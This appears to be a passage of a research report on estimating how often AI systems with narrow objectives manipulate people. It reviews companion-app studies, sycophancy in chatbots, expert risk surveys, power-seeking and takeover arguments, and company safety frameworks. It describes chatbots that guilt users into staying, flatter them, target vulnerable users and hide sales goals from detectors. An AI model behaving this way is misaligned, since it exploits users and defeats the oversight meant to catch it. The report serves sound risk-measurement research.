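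Disempowerment potential also differs from manipulation. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what users already believed, and it seldom invented false information. Most users actively sought that agreement. Such flattery may count as manipulation under some of the definitions in section 1, but a user who asks for a finished message and sends it has not necessarily been manipulated. A chatbot that subtly favoured a sponsor's product, however, might not fall into any of these categories.

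The study does support the argument in section 4 that training on users' ratings can reward harmful answers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Disempowerment potential became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but it's unclear whether this reflects a change in the models or in the people who submitted ratings.

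### Companion apps that don't want you to leave

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many of these apps earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, tests how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, the researchers exchanged four messages with the chatbot, said goodbye and recorded its reply. Two of them then checked every reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or the promise of a secret.

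| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye (of 200) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's main figure, 37.4%, leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of each conversation with the real apps, and the researchers picked the goodbyes from a prepared list. The two readers almost always agreed, but about a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which some people might consider harmless. Without those replies, the rate would be about 25%.

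This rate is a share of goodbyes, which De Freitas and colleagues found in only 11.5 to 23.2% of real conversations in three other datasets. If that range also applied to the five apps, a user would get one of these replies in about 4 to 9% of conversations, or roughly one to three times a month if they talked to their companion once a day.

The tactics keep people in the conversation, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, people who said goodbye stayed for another 98 seconds on average when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral reply. Every manipulative reply increased the time people stayed, but enjoyment did not explain the increase. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. Anger led people to write more, but it did not explain the extra time. Three quarters of the people who wrote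 back repeated that they wanted to leave.

It isn't clear why the apps behave this way. The difference between Flourish and the others is consistent with the pursuit of engagement being the cause, but one app is a very small comparison group. The developers may have trained their models on engagement or instructed them to keep people talking. The models may also have imitated clingy characters from fiction, and users created the characters on Character.ai. As with the feed experiments in section 3, observing what a system does can't show whether it learned to do so because the behavior was rewarded.

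### What zero cases can rule out

Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, but that doesn't mean its rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

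because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For Flourish, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. An app with that rate and a million goodbyes a day would manipulate 15,000 people daily, and would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing the test. (The AISI table gives a slightly higher limit for its 44 runs without incidents because it uses two-sided intervals.)

Larger tests can rule out lower rates. Yue and colleagues looked for 15 strategies in 13,000 conversations and never found two of them, including the flat denial of facts. The upper limit on the rate of each is therefore about 0.023%, or one in 4,300 conversations. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, a tester would need about three million conversations without a case.

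This calculation also assumes that the judge detects every case of manipulation. If it detects only a share *s* of cases, the limit rises to about 3/(*sn*). With a judge that misses half of them, the limit for 200 clean attempts would be 3% instead of 1.5%. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of manipulation at all, clean tests can't set a limit on how often that kind occurs, however many are run.

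Tests must also include the people a model would manipulate. In the training experiments in section 4, chatbots learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. A test that drew 50 users at random from that population would have a 36% chance of including none of that 2%, and running more conversations with the same 50 users wouldn't change that.

### Why covert manipulation goes uncounted

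Clumsy manipulation is the easiest to count. Any reader can spot an AI companion begging its user not to leave, but an assistant that presents a biased comparison in a neutral tone may look helpful. When Jiang and colleagues told open models to hide their goal, steering fell by about half, but the models exploited customers' money worries about as much as before. One reply seemed to compare costs evenly, then ended with a financing offer that suited the seller.

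Their detectors could still recognise exploitation in such replies, but could barely detect whether the steering came from a hidden goal. Two human readers tried the same task on 50 replies, in which the steering came from either a model with a hidden goal or a model with no goal, and were right 56% and 66% of the time. Outside auditors would have the same problem, because they can read the conversation but not the company's instructions. The detectors also missed exploitation more often among the customers most at risk. They missed 15 to 29% of open models' exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a difficulty, depending on the kind of difficulty, compared with 8 to 16% for customers who had said the opposite.

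Complaints can't fill the gap, because people don't report influence they haven't noticed. Most of the Claude users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. Each record also covers only one conversation, so if a chatbot shifted someone's views a little in each of 100 conversations, all 100 might be rated "none".

For all these reasons, counts of manipulation in real use probably miss much of the covert kind, even if false alarms inflate the total. A company could estimate part of what it misses by mixing test conversations into its records. For example, it could have a model with a secret sales goal write 500 of them and see how many its classifier flags. If the classifier caught 300, the company would know that it misses about 40% of manipulation of that kind. The test wouldn't measure how often the classifier misses tactics that the test's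 designers didn't think of.

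## What probabilities have experts given?

Tests and chat records describe existing systems, so some researchers ask experts for probabilities to estimate what future systems will do. The surveys in this section asked about larger events, mostly catastrophes, in which manipulation by AI agents with narrow objectives may play a part. None asked how likely such agents are to manipulate people.

### The MIT Delphi study

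Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to well-known colleagues, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding a question. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

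MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, asked experts to assume "Business as Usual", meaning that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. The question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the risk between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They answered again for a scenario called "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

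Harm counted as catastrophic if it included more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or something on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. If experts expected several types of harm, they had to judge the risk by the most severe one, so a risk could be catastrophic without killing anyone.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table shows the four risks most closely related to manipulation.

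| Risk | What it covers | Experts in this area | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, possibly by manipulating people | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | People handing key decisions to AI, or AI decisions that reduce human control | 127 | 5–18% | 5–10% |
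| Overreliance and unsafe use | Emotional or practical dependence on AI, and trust that others can exploit | 111 | 5–18% | 5–10% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People using AI to cheat or manipulate others | 93 | 5–18% | 5–10% |

The ranges are bounds inferred from the study's general results. With mitigations, every risk was at 5% or more, and these four were not among the five above 10%, so each was between 5% and 10%. The largest drops between the two scenarios were 8 to 10 percentage points, so the last three risks in the table probably fell by no more than about 8 points, from 18% or less under business as usual. Overreliance is probably near the bottom of its range, because it ranked 20th of the 24 risks by average severity.

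A fifth risk, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", had the highest probability of catastrophe, at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. Its definition includes persuasion and manipulation, but also weapons development and cyberattacks.

### One kind of manipulation, several categories

The feed in section 1 that polarised its users to get more clicks could fit several of these categories. "AI pursuing its own goals" includes *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The feed also reduces its users' autonomy, and a separate category covers "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their beliefs. Adding the probabilities would count the same event more than once. Using only the 17% would leave out some manipulation and include systems that do harm without influencing anyone, for example by breaking into computers.

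The category names may also have led experts to answer different questions. One participant wrote that no AI tools were yet advanced enough to "create their own goals". But a feed can manipulate people without creating its own goal, since the company has already given it one. An expert who took a category name literally might have left out such systems, even though the definition includes them.

The severity scale is also a problem because its ten areas of harm, which include finance, privacy and democratic norms, leave out damage to a person's ability to make her own decisions. If a feed made ten million people slightly more extreme, it isn't clear where the experts should have counted that. This may be one reason overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed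 concerns the scale doesn't fully capture, or may have found risks outside their own fields more alarming.

Experts could interpret even the financial threshold differently. One participant treated $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year, and argued that scams already cost the world far more than that. On this reading, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain if all scams involving AI count, whereas the panel's average estimate was at most about 18%. Other experts may have counted only the losses that AI adds. Another participant asked whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI, which the question didn't specify.

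### A share of a catastrophe

In their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a question closer to narrow objectives. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they contacted, 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They then assigned probabilities to five scenarios for how it had happened and to an "other" category.

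In one scenario, from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), society gradually hands control to systems that pursue easily measured goals, until people can no longer change course. As an example, Christiano contrasts persuading someone with helping her find out what is true. Persuasion is easier to measure, so a system trained on measurements will tend to get better at it.

Two other scenarios also involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a single superintelligent system takes control, and in the other, many systems seek influence and eventually escape human control together. The median respondent gave these two scenarios and the one about easily measured goals a combined probability of 50%. The rest was for war, deliberate misuse and other causes. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

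These figures are shares of the total risk of catastrophe, so they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from easily measured goals and an 8% chance of one from all other causes. Easily measured goals then account for 20% of the total risk. If governments reduce the risk from other causes to 2%, that share rises to 50%, even though the risk from easily measured goals is still 2%.

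A share also doesn't measure the risk of manipulation that falls short of a catastrophe. Feeds might manipulate a billion people in every plausible future, including those in which humanity does well. Manipulation would then be almost certain, whatever share respondents gave to easily measured goals.

### Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 79% thought that the manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. This figure measures concern rather than probability, and it doesn't separate government-ordered propaganda from influence that a system learns because it raises the system's score.

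The survey did ask for probabilities of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about future AI advances in general, and 10% when it asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI. But loss of control is one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Part of the gap may arise because different respondents answered the two questions and people tend to give round numbers. Still, a question's wording can apparently shift answers by as much as many real disagreements do.

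In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median *superforecaster*, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, put it at about 0.4%. "Persuasion" in the name refers to participants trying to change each other's minds, not to persuasion by AI.

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournament estimates of a 0.01 to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and note that the tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap, but nobody can say how much, because no group gave estimates under both.

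### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Another way to get a probability is to break an argument into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help them. He estimated the following probabilities for the period up to 2070.

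| Step | Probability if the earlier steps are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
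| This disempowers nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022, Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%.

Carlsmith lists persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that can bring power, along with science, engineering and military strategy. In the later steps of the argument, a system could also gain power through manipulation, for example by talking an employee into giving it access to a company's computers. But none of the six steps requires manipulation. A system could take over by hacking alone, and a feed could manipulate all its users without planning to gain power. The 5% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of manipulation.

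Small changes in the probability of each step change the product considerably. If each probability were ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product would be about 13%. If each were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall probabilities ranging from far below 0.01% to more than 75%.

Critics of this method also argue that splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look unlikely. People are reluctant to put any step near 100%, so each extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%, even if the twelve steps describe the same argument in more detail. The method leaves out other routes to the same outcome. But it can expose a weak step that readers would miss in a persuasive story.

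### Beth Barnes on persuasive AI

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) has estimates that are specifically about persuasion. She describes three capabilities and gives a probability for each:

- **Highly competent persuasion (15%):** A person knows that the AI may be lying to her and talks to it for as long as she likes. There is about a 50% chance that she comes to trust it more than other sources, at least for the next few days.
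- **A companion (30%):** After some months, there is about a 50% chance that a person has bonded with the AI, which then influences her opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would.
- **An assistant (30%):** There is about a 50% chance that a person turns to the AI for advice on questions where she can't check the answer, and lets it filter her information.

The 15% and 30% are probabilities that about $100 million of work, on top of general progress in machine learning, could produce the capability at least a year before AI can do long-term strategic planning. The estimates exclude cases where the capability arrives at the same time as strategic planning, because Barnes thinks the main danger would then be AI systems that seek power. She considers separately whether anyone would build such a system and how society would react, so the percentages are not forecasts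 of what will happen.

She thinks persuasion is feasible mainly because it is easy to train. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to have 30 million ten-minute conversations and report their opinions afterward. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train the predictive model described in section 5.

Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution probably made people hard to manipulate in short conversations with strangers. Political campaigns have found no easy way to change people's views at scale, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. People's answers just after a conversation may also differ from what they believe later, so a system trained on those answers might learn to produce only brief or superficial changes.

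Barnes thinks the threat from persuasion, as distinct from the general problem of controlling AI, is perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from standard scenarios in which AI pursues the wrong goals. Because the two overlap, she alternatively suggests that about a quarter of such catastrophes would involve large-scale persuasion. If the total risk were Carlsmith's 5%, the first estimate would imply a separate risk of 0.5%, and the second would imply a risk of 1.25%, included in the 5%. Neither estimate covers manipulation that does less than existential harm.

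She calls her probabilities for the three capabilities "very made-up numbers" and expects them to change a lot with more thought. She also warned that training on simple customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody wanted to build a persuasive system. OpenAI's account of its 2025 GPT-4o update, described in section 4, fits that warning. The warning is the part of her essay closest to manipulation by an agent with a narrow objective, but she didn't give a probability for it.

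### Who answered, and how the format may have affected them

The Delphi panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* was broad, with risk managers from financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. But 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, even though those companies have the best data on how their systems affect users.

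People who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its risks. Saeri and colleagues tracked invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that self-selection may have raised the estimates, and that asking people to rate risks in their own fields may have done so too. They also note that specialists in a subject tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

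The specialists could still be right. They may know about dangers that generalists overlook, and superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about the near future. The surveys can't show which group is better at predicting events that have never happened.

The question format may also have affected the answers. Someone who has to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each to be safe. That would help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even with mitigations, although the risks are as different as cyberattacks and AI that works less well for some groups of people. In later rounds, participants also saw charts of the others' answers and a form already filled in with their own, both of which could have anchored them to earlier numbers. The study can't separate this anchoring from experts changing or keeping their answers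 for good reasons.

An average can also hide disagreement. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 85%. The average is 21%, which none of them gave as an estimate. The experts in the Delphi study differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and disagreement was relatively large for misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4%, shows only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

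### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The experts in these surveys have no track record showing whether their forecasts are well calibrated, because no AI system has caused an existential catastrophe and Carlsmith's forecast runs until 2070. Weather forecasters can check their calibration quickly by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predicted a 30% chance of rain.

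The Delphi forecasts run only until 2030, but even they will be hard to score. At least 10% for 18 risks and at least 5% for the other six adds up to an expected 2.1 or more catastrophic outcomes among the 24. If the risks were independent, the probability that none of them led to a catastrophe would be at most

$$0.9^{18}\times 0.95^{6}\approx 11\%.$$

Five years without a catastrophe would then be fairly strong evidence that the estimates were too high. But the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. In the extreme case, where a catastrophe from any of the other risks always came with one from dangerous capabilities, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 78.5%, so those five years would be weak evidence. Governments may also take new measures against AI risks, in which case nobody will learn what would have happened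 under business as usual. And if society loses much of its trust in information, experts will probably disagree about whether the loss was catastrophic and whether AI was to blame.

Defenders of such estimates can reply that refusing to give numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. A person who calls manipulation "a serious risk" could mean 1% or 50%, and others can't tell whether they disagree. Others can examine and correct a stated number. For example, a critic who accepts most of Carlsmith's argument but thinks that safe systems will be much harder to build might raise the probability of the third step from 40% to 80%. That would double the total to about 10%, and readers could see exactly where the two disagree. The Delphi study's data and many of the experts' reasons are public, so others can check how much the averages depend on a few high answers.

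This reply justifies writing the numbers down, but it doesn't make them accurate. The numbers are most useful for comparing risks that the same people rated on the same scale, and for finding the assumptions people disagree about. They are much less useful as absolute probabilities, particularly of manipulation, which no question covered separately.

Researchers could improve on this by asking experts to predict results that will be known soon. For instance, before anyone repeats Jiang and colleagues' test in section 6 on next year's models, experts could predict how much more often the models will exploit customers who are short of money than those who aren't. This would give a rate for one setting, not the probability of a catastrophe, but it would concern manipulation by agents with a narrow goal. The experts would also learn within a year how accurate their predictions were.

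## Can the evidence be combined into one estimate?

An AI system with a narrow objective manipulates someone only if influencing people raises the system's score, training or instructions lead the system to try it, and an attempt works. People who use the system more often are also likely to encounter more attempts. In principle, researchers could estimate each of these factors and calculate how many people a system will manipulate, but the result depends heavily on how the factors are connected.

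### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation contains a manipulative attempt, *s* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *n* the number of conversations a person has. The probability that a given conversation contains a successful attempt is then *ps*. If conversations are independent and all have the same chances, section 6's formula for seeing no cases also gives the probability of at least one success:

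$$1-(1-ps)^n.$$

The system's incentive has no separate symbol because it affects the estimate through *p*. A system that gains more from influencing people will probably try to do so more often, if it encounters that gain during training.

In an example with invented numbers, each user has 500 conversations a year with a chatbot, and 5% of its attempts at manipulation succeed. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an attempt, the chatbot manipulates 2.5% of its users within the year. If one in 100 does, it manipulates 22%. The higher rate produces ten times as many successful attempts but only about nine times as many manipulated users, because some are manipulated more than once.

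### The same average with different people

Everyone in that example is equally easy to manipulate. Suppose instead that 5% of people always yield and the other 95% never do. The average attempt still succeeds 5% of the time, but the share of users affected is now 0.05 × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ], where the term in brackets is the probability that a person receives at least one attempt.

| Conversations with an attempt | Users affected if everyone yields to 5% of attempts | Users affected if 5% of people always yield |
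|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 22% | 5.0% |

If the chatbot attempts manipulation in 1% of conversations, it succeeds equally often in both populations, on average once a year for every four users. Over that year it manipulates 22% of users in the uniform population, mostly once each, and 5% of users in the mixed population, about five times each. The gap grows with use, and after 5,000 conversations per user the chatbot would have manipulated 92% of the uniform population and still only 5% of the mixed one.

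The formula fails for the mixed population because one person's conversations aren't independent. Each person either always yields or always resists, so 500 conversations with the same person reveal no more than one would. Real people probably fall between the two cases. As long as the chatbot treats everyone alike, differences between people reduce the number affected for any given average.

An experiment with one conversation per participant can't distinguish the two populations, since 5% of attempts succeed in both. Researchers would need to test each person several times. Sabour and colleagues (section 5) came close by giving each participant three situations. In the financial ones, 61.4% of choices shifted to a harmful option when the chatbot had a hidden goal. If every choice had the same chance of shifting, about 23% of participants would have shifted in all three situations and about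 6% in none. Higher percentages in both groups would suggest that some people are easier to sway than others.

People also differ in how much they use a chatbot. Suppose that 1% of conversations include a manipulation attempt and everyone yields to 5% of attempts. If every user has 500 conversations a year, 22% of users are affected. If 90% of users have only 100 conversations a year and the rest have 4,100, the average is still 500, but the share affected drops to 13%.

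Averages can also understate the problem. In the training experiments in section 4, chatbots learned to single out the simulated users who rewarded harmful answers. If a chatbot made attempts in 0.1% of all conversations but directed every one at the 5% of users who always yield, those users would meet an attempt in 2% of their conversations, and every attempt would succeed. Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average success rate would then underestimate the number of successes by a factor of 20. Nearly all of the vulnerable 5% would be affected within a year.

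### Which inputs have numbers

Researchers have measured parts of every link, but in different settings.

| Input | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from influence | Gains for recommenders and chatbots trained on simulated users | The size of the gain for a commercial system |
| Attempt rate (*p*) | Manipulative cues, steering and dark patterns in tests, plus a few related behaviours in real chats | The rate per ordinary conversation for a deployed system trained on a narrow objective |
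| Success rate (*s*) | The effect of a whole conversation with a chatbot that has a hidden goal | The effect of a single manipulative attempt, especially on vulnerable people |
| Conversations (*n*) | Total numbers of users, which companies sometimes publish | The use of each person, linked to how often the system targets her and how easily she yields |

The attempt rates in sections 5 and 6 also use different units, as they are shares of replies, goodbyes or conversations. Some come from prompts that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. Putting one of these rates into the formula with a success rate from another experiment would give an estimate that looks precise but doesn't describe any real system.

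The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues measured both attempts and effects for one model, so they come closest to giving both *p* and *s*. If the formula were correct for these experiments, a conversation with a manipulative cue would be about equally likely to change someone's mind whatever the chatbot's instructions. In the policy studies, about 37% of conversations with the hidden-goal chatbot would contain a cue if cues occur independently. That chatbot changed the minds of about 14 more opponents in every 100 than the information cards did. If cues caused the whole difference, *s* would be 14/37, or about 38%.

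The chatbot with instructions to manipulate would use a cue in about 84% of its conversations. With the same *s*, it should have changed the minds of about 32 more opponents in every 100 than the cards did, and 18 more than the hidden-goal chatbot. The actual difference between the two chatbots was about 3 in every 100, and a difference above 9 is hard to reconcile with the data. So most of the effect doesn't seem to come from the cues the researchers counted. Both chatbots also argued their case, which can change minds without any of those cues.

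Akbulut and colleagues note that a strong link between attempts and outcomes would let developers predict a model's impact from its behaviour before releasing it. Without that link, a measured attempt rate can't be used as a success rate, and multiplying the two rates may not show how often manipulation succeeds.

### What a risk model could add

The simplest tool risk analysts have for steps that affect each other is an *event tree*, which starts from one event and branches at each uncertain step. For example, an analyst might think there is a 50% chance that a new chatbot would earn better ratings by manipulating people and, if so, a 40% chance that training will lead it to do so. Together, these give a 20% chance that the chatbot manipulates people. If it does, it makes an attempt in 1% of conversations and affects 22% of its users, as in the uniform example above; otherwise, it affects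 nobody.

The risk to a randomly chosen user is 20% of 22%, or about 4.4%. But with ten million users, either about 2.2 million people are affected or none are, so the average of 440,000 is not a possible outcome. Because all users share the same chatbot, this uncertainty doesn't average out across them the way chance differences between conversations do. A company that reported only the 4.4% would hide a one in five chance of manipulating millions of people.

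A *Bayesian network* is more flexible. It is a diagram in which each uncertain variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. It resembles the causal influence diagrams in section 2, but has numbers in place of a decision to optimise. An analyst could include a variable for how vulnerable a user is, with arrows to both the attempt rate and the success rate. The network would then handle the targeting example correctly, because it wouldn't multiply two averages taken over different people. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also describes *copulas*, functions that model how risk variables depend on each other. They would suit an analyst who thinks that heavy users are also more vulnerable but can't say why.

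When data are scarce, the same paper recommends starting from experts' probabilities and updating them as new evidence arrives. Suppose experts think that about 1% of a chatbot's conversations contain an attempt at manipulation, and this belief is given the same weight as 100 observed conversations, one of which contained an attempt. Testers then find two attempts in 2,000 new conversations. The updated estimate is (1 + 2)/(100 + 2,000), or about 0.14%, which is much closer to the testers' rate of 0.1% than to the experts' 1%.

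This works only if the 2,000 conversations resemble real use. If the testers' simulated users are less lonely or gullible than the chatbot's real users, the updated estimate will be more precise than the starting guess but will describe the wrong population. The starting guess can also be biased. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. For instance, experts asked just after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update might have overestimated how often chatbots flatter and underestimated less visible kinds of influence.

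*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds a model of this type for cybersecurity. It selects attack scenarios and first models the risk without AI. It then estimates each factor using indicators such as an AI model's scores on hacking tests, joins the factors in a Bayesian network, and samples from the network to estimate how much AI raises the expected harm. The paper also compares human experts' estimates with those of language models.

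It isn't clear that anyone has published an equivalent for manipulation by agents with narrow objectives, and copying the cyber model would be difficult. That model covers misuse, in which a human attacker has already decided to do harm. For an agent that nobody told to manipulate, analysts would also have to estimate how likely it is to start. They would need a baseline, but people often don't notice manipulation, so there is no count comparable to reported break-ins. They would also need a test whose scores predict success at manipulating real people, and counts of manipulative cues don't reliably predict that.

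A model could still show how uncertain the estimate is. If *s* = 5% and *n* = 500, as before, and an analyst knows only that *p* lies between one conversation in 100,000 and one in 100, the share of users affected could be anything from 0.025% to 22%. If the analyst treats each tenfold step in *p*'s range as equally likely, the median share is about 0.8% and the average about 3.4%. Either could appear in a headline as "the risk of manipulation", although they come from the same assumptions and differ by a factor of four. The range is wide because *p* is so uncertain, so measuring *p* to within a factor of two would be a far more useful next step here than improving the estimate of *n*.

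### Google's capability level

Companies and regulators have to make decisions without such a model, and their rules differ greatly in how they treat a change in a system's behaviour. For example, a company might retrain its chatbot on users' ratings, and the share of conversations with a manipulative attempt might rise from 0.1% to 1%. In the uniform population, the share of users affected in a year would then rise from 2.5% to 22%, even though the chatbot was no better at manipulating than before.

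Google relies mainly on *critical capability levels*, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is reasonably expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and describes research on severe manipulation risk as nascent.

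The definition uses expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, but it doesn't require Google to state that probability. It also doesn't specify how large a change in beliefs counts as substantial. Google uses tests, expert assessments and other information to judge how close a model is to the threshold, and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

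The human studies by Akbulut and colleagues are part of this process. They explain the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind (2026) connects the research to the new threshold. It is difficult to compare the studies' measurements with the threshold, because deciding whether they indicate severe harm requires judging how the results would carry over to real elections, investments or medical decisions, and how many people would be affected.

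The threshold also concerns a different danger. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit the model's abilities, whereas the danger in the example is an agent that manipulates users because this raises its own score. A model that crossed the threshold would be more dangerous in both ways.

The retrained chatbot might not attract any attention under these rules. Google fully reassesses a released model if an update brings meaningful new capabilities or better performance that could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An update that only made manipulation attempts more frequent wouldn't obviously qualify. Google does monitor models after release and considers the scale of a release and past incidents, but for manipulation it makes this detailed assessment of the remaining risk only for models that have reached the threshold. It considers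 the risk from a model below the threshold acceptable because the model supposedly can't contribute much to severe harm.

That reasoning is sound if severe harm requires exceptional skill. It is weaker for agents with narrow objectives, because a mediocre manipulator that tries often and has hundreds of millions of users may affect more people than a brilliant one that seldom tries. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds, or *tracked capability levels*, to detect less extreme risks earlier. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and misaligned AI, but not manipulation, though Google says it may add more. One existing level, for misaligned AI, lets Google consider how inclined a model is to misbehave. A similar provision for manipulation would bring *p* into the assessment.

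### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it in April 2025, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself as the tracked risks. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the AI capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
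- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm wasn't possible in the same form with the tools available in 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but does not say which criterion they fail. It adds that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. The company continues to study persuasion, prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations.

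Slow and scattered harm fits the last criterion poorly. In section 1's invented example, a chatbot with ten million users seriously harmed about 7,300 of them a year. If those harms were grave injuries, there would be enough of them to meet OpenAI's definition. But they would happen one at a time over the year, and the company could prevent more by changing the chatbot. Propaganda and high-pressure sales also existed long before 2021, though not in the form of a chatbot that adapts to each of ten million people.

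These features make manipulation less urgent than a biological weapon, but they don't make it less likely. Google also expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly, and thinks society can defend itself. But it draws a milder conclusion, and recommends less costly security than for its most dangerous capabilities while still keeping a threshold for manipulation.

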